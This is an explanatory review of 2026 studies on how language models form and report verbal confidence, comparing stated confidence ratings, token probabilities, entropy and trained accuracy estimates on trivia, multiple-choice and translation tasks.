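In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which was also used in the earlier experiment on abstention. Gemma first answered trivia questions, 77.4% of them correctly. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and had Gemma rate the answer on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out its reasoning. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

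A model might compute its rating only when it has to produce one, or it might evaluate the answer earlier and then retrieve the result. The order of the prompt makes this testable, because the request for a rating came after the answer. A transformer's hidden state at any position depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at the newline that ended the answer could not reflect the request. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must already have computed something relevant to the rating.

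The researchers tried five interventions:

- **Steering.** They steered hidden states as in the abstention experiment, using the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. At the newline, this raised or lowered ratings, most strongly at layers 21–25. At the final colon, where the model produces its rating, the effect peaked later, at layers 30–35.
- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed ratings down to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token's state recovered none.
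- **Noising.** Replacing the newline's hidden state with an average over other questions partly disrupted the ratings.
- **Swapping.** They gave a highly rated answer the newline state from a poorly rated answer to another question, which lowered its rating. The reverse swap raised ratings. Both effects went beyond the disruption from swaps between answers with similar ratings.
- **Blocking attention.** Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, preventing it from attending to the newline changed about 21%.

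The swaps are the strongest evidence that the newline's state contains information about confidence in general, because the donor state came from an unrelated question. Together with the order of the layers, they suggest that the model collects information from the answer at the newline and retrieves it at the colon.

Information about confidence can also reach the colon by routes other than the newline. With the full prompt, which had over a hundred tokens of instructions after the answer, blocking the direct link from colon to newline had no effect. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and exempting only the newline reduced this to 40%. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked at the newline but noising had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the model's written reasoning,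 so it could probably reach the colon from there.

Kumaran and colleagues show that the evaluation precedes the request for a rating. They also conclude that it forms automatically while a model generates an answer, but this is less certain because their interventions took place while Gemma processed an answer placed in its prompt. The hidden states would be identical to those during writing only if all the preceding text were identical, but the rating prompt began by announcing an answer that the model had given before. That announcement might itself cause an evaluation.

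### What the rating adds to token probabilities

To find out whether the newline's state merely summarises token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues predicted the ratings with linear regression. As a baseline, they used six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then added the activations and measured the gain in explained variance:

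$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}$$

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance in ratings. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

Timing helps explain the difference, because a model computes the output entropy for each token before that token appears, but computes the newline's hidden state after the complete answer. A model could spread probability across several first words for a name, then evaluate how well the whole name fits the question only after generating it. Consistent with this, steering, patching and noising the last position before the answer had no effect on the rating, even though the hidden state there produces the distribution for the first answer token.

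A model can therefore have an assessment of its answer that output entropy does not show. Similarly, G. and Lindsey found that Llama's reports of prefilled text did not depend on its representations of entropy and surprise. But the size of the gap in Gemma is uncertain. The baseline used the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, not the entropy of each distribution, which also depends on the alternatives. A linear regression could also miss a curved relationship between log-probability and confidence.

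More importantly, the 38% is a share of the variation in ratings, not in correctness. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, so the other influences on the rating did not make it a better predictor overall. Some of them, such as how familiar the topic is, could be irrelevant to correctness. The rating's extra information would be most useful if ratings were low for wrong answers with high token probabilities. This could be tested by computing the rating's AUROC on only the answers with high token probabilities.

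### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can also train a model to estimate its chance of being right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would assign to the correct option, which the researchers call its accuracy on that question.

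Without training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). The researchers then trained small additions to the weights together with a linear readout of the last hidden state. The readout's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the trained estimates were read from activations rather than stated in words.

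The researchers also compared the estimates with what they call output consistency:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options, so $C$ is 0 for an even spread and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency $C$ is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

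The table shows how the trained estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated with accuracy and with consistency. The researchers repeated the training with a readout from the middle of the network.

| Questions | Readout | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Last layer | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medicine | Middle layer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | Last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
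| Arithmetic | Middle layer | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The arithmetic test questions were multiplications by a single digit, close to the sums and harder multiplications used in training. The medical test covered new topics, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic received questions about science or medicine, their estimates also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models learned to estimate consistency early in training and accuracy later, but on science and medicine they learned to estimate accuracy only for the training questions.

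A simple calculation explains why such training may not help with confident errors. Training minimised the squared difference between the estimate and the accuracy, and the estimate that does this best is the average accuracy of all the questions the model can't tell apart. Suppose there are 100 questions on which a model gives one option a probability of 0.97, and that option is right on 80 of them. If nothing else distinguishes the questions, the best estimate for every one is

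$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.778$$

The estimates are correct on average but do not help identify the 20 errors. The medical results for Qwen3.5-9B fit this account. Its estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and were far too high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero. On questions close to the training data, a model can do better by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

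Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors from its own internal state. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the models made their estimates before answering, whereas Gemma's evaluation formed after the answer. Tan and colleagues' probes used the finished answer and detected many repeated errors, but they may not have relied on the answering model's own uncertainty. A fairer test of the suggestion would train the same models to rate finished answers and test them only on answers with low entropy.

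*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes another way to improve the estimates, which is to give a model a record of its own earlier tasks, including its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. Calibration improved as the record grew. A record from another model usually worked nearly as well, but it failed where the two models made different errors. Unlike entropy, the record includes whether similar answers turned out to be right.

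### One answer measured under several prompts

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the choice of prompt can decide the result. They gave five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, making 20 settings, and asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and recomputed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. Their token score is the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities, which depends only on average surprise:

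$$c_{\text{token}} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_t\Big)$$

| Prompt before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt, asking for a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which was much higher than the token score's AUROC after the bare question but lower than its AUROC after the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 settings. In 8 of them, changing the prompt reversed which measure was better, by more than the statistical uncertainty. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, had shifts at least as large.

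Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short answer. Adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC by only −0.002. One likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a reply that starts directly with a name gets a low probability even if the model has no doubt about the name. The token score then partly measures uncertainty about wording. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both prompts there asked for a single letter and the AUROC comparison never reversed.

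Kim and Kang's results with the original prompt resemble those for Gemma, where the log-probabilities also came from the prompt that produced the answer. Token probability scored higher in both studies, 0.757 to 0.702 and 0.75 to 0.71. These results slightly favour token probability for deciding whether a model should give its own short answer.

Stated confidence also has measurement problems. On trivia questions, models rated the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 higher than another accepted form. They rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher on average than a plausible wrong one, and in 68% of pairs they rated it no higher. If models evaluate how well an answer fits its question, as Kumaran and colleagues propose, that evaluation was weak in these smaller models.

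A small test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) was much more favourable to stated confidence. It used 100 trivia questions and two models. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All the samples agreed on four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight.

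Those figures imply that stated confidence was low on some errors that sampling would have missed. AUROC averages over the errors, so with nine errors and an AUROC of 0.956, the shortfalls from a perfect score total 9 × 0.044, or about 0.4. Even if the four repeated errors accounted for all of it, their own AUROC would be about 0.9. This assumes that both figures cover the same errors, and four cases are far too few for a general claim. The ratings were also somewhat unstable, since switching between equivalent prompts changed them by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to reverse 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8.

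### Stated confidence in translation

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, compared stated confidence with output entropy. Aya23 and Llama3-70B had translated English texts into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, and human annotators had marked the errors. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model either to list the doubtful parts of a translation or to rate each word or token with a number or a label such as "fairly certain". They didn't tell the models that the translations were their own.

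The table gives averages over the five languages. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and its maximum is 1. The last column gives the rank correlation between stated confidence and certainty as measured by entropy. Each cell gives the result for Aya23 first, then Llama3-70B.

| Measure | F1 | Calibration error | Correlation with entropy |
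|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.04 / 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.10 | – |
| Output entropy | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.05 | – |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.05 / 0.11 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.17 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.13 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.23 | −0.07 / 0.08 |
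| Label for each token | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.04 / −0.03 |

Stated confidence and entropy were about equally good at finding errors in Aya23's translations, and word ratings were somewhat better than entropy in Llama's, but all the error-detection scores were low. Entropy had the lowest average calibration error for both models, but this is weak evidence that it works well because errors were rare. The F1 of random guessing roughly equals the error rate, which implies that about 4% to 6% of tokens were wrong. At that rate, giving every token a confidence of 0.95 would produce a calibration error of about 0.01 without distinguishing correct tokens from wrong ones.

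Stated confidence agreed very little with probability and entropy about which tokens were doubtful. Even within single languages, no correlation exceeded 0.19. Synonyms are one reason, since a model may divide its probability between several good translations and then rate the chosen word highly. Some of the disagreement also comes from how coarse the ratings were. Nearly 97% of Aya23's numerical word ratings were multiples of 0.2, so many words shared the same rating and ranking them gave little information. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models have two separate internal signals. Because both kinds of measure beat random guessing while agreeing so little, flagging tokens that either one marks as doubtful might find more errors, but with more false alarms.

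Agreement between stated confidence and the output distribution seems to depend on how closely tokens correspond to answers. It was strongest for single-letter answers, where Qwen3.5-9B's trained estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency on medical questions. For Gemma's short trivia answers, the six log-probability summaries predicted the rating with a correlation of 0.32, and the correlations for translation were lower. Training could instead explain the difference, since only the multiple-choice models had learned to estimate their accuracy. Comparing untrained ratings from one model across all three tasks would separate the two explanations.
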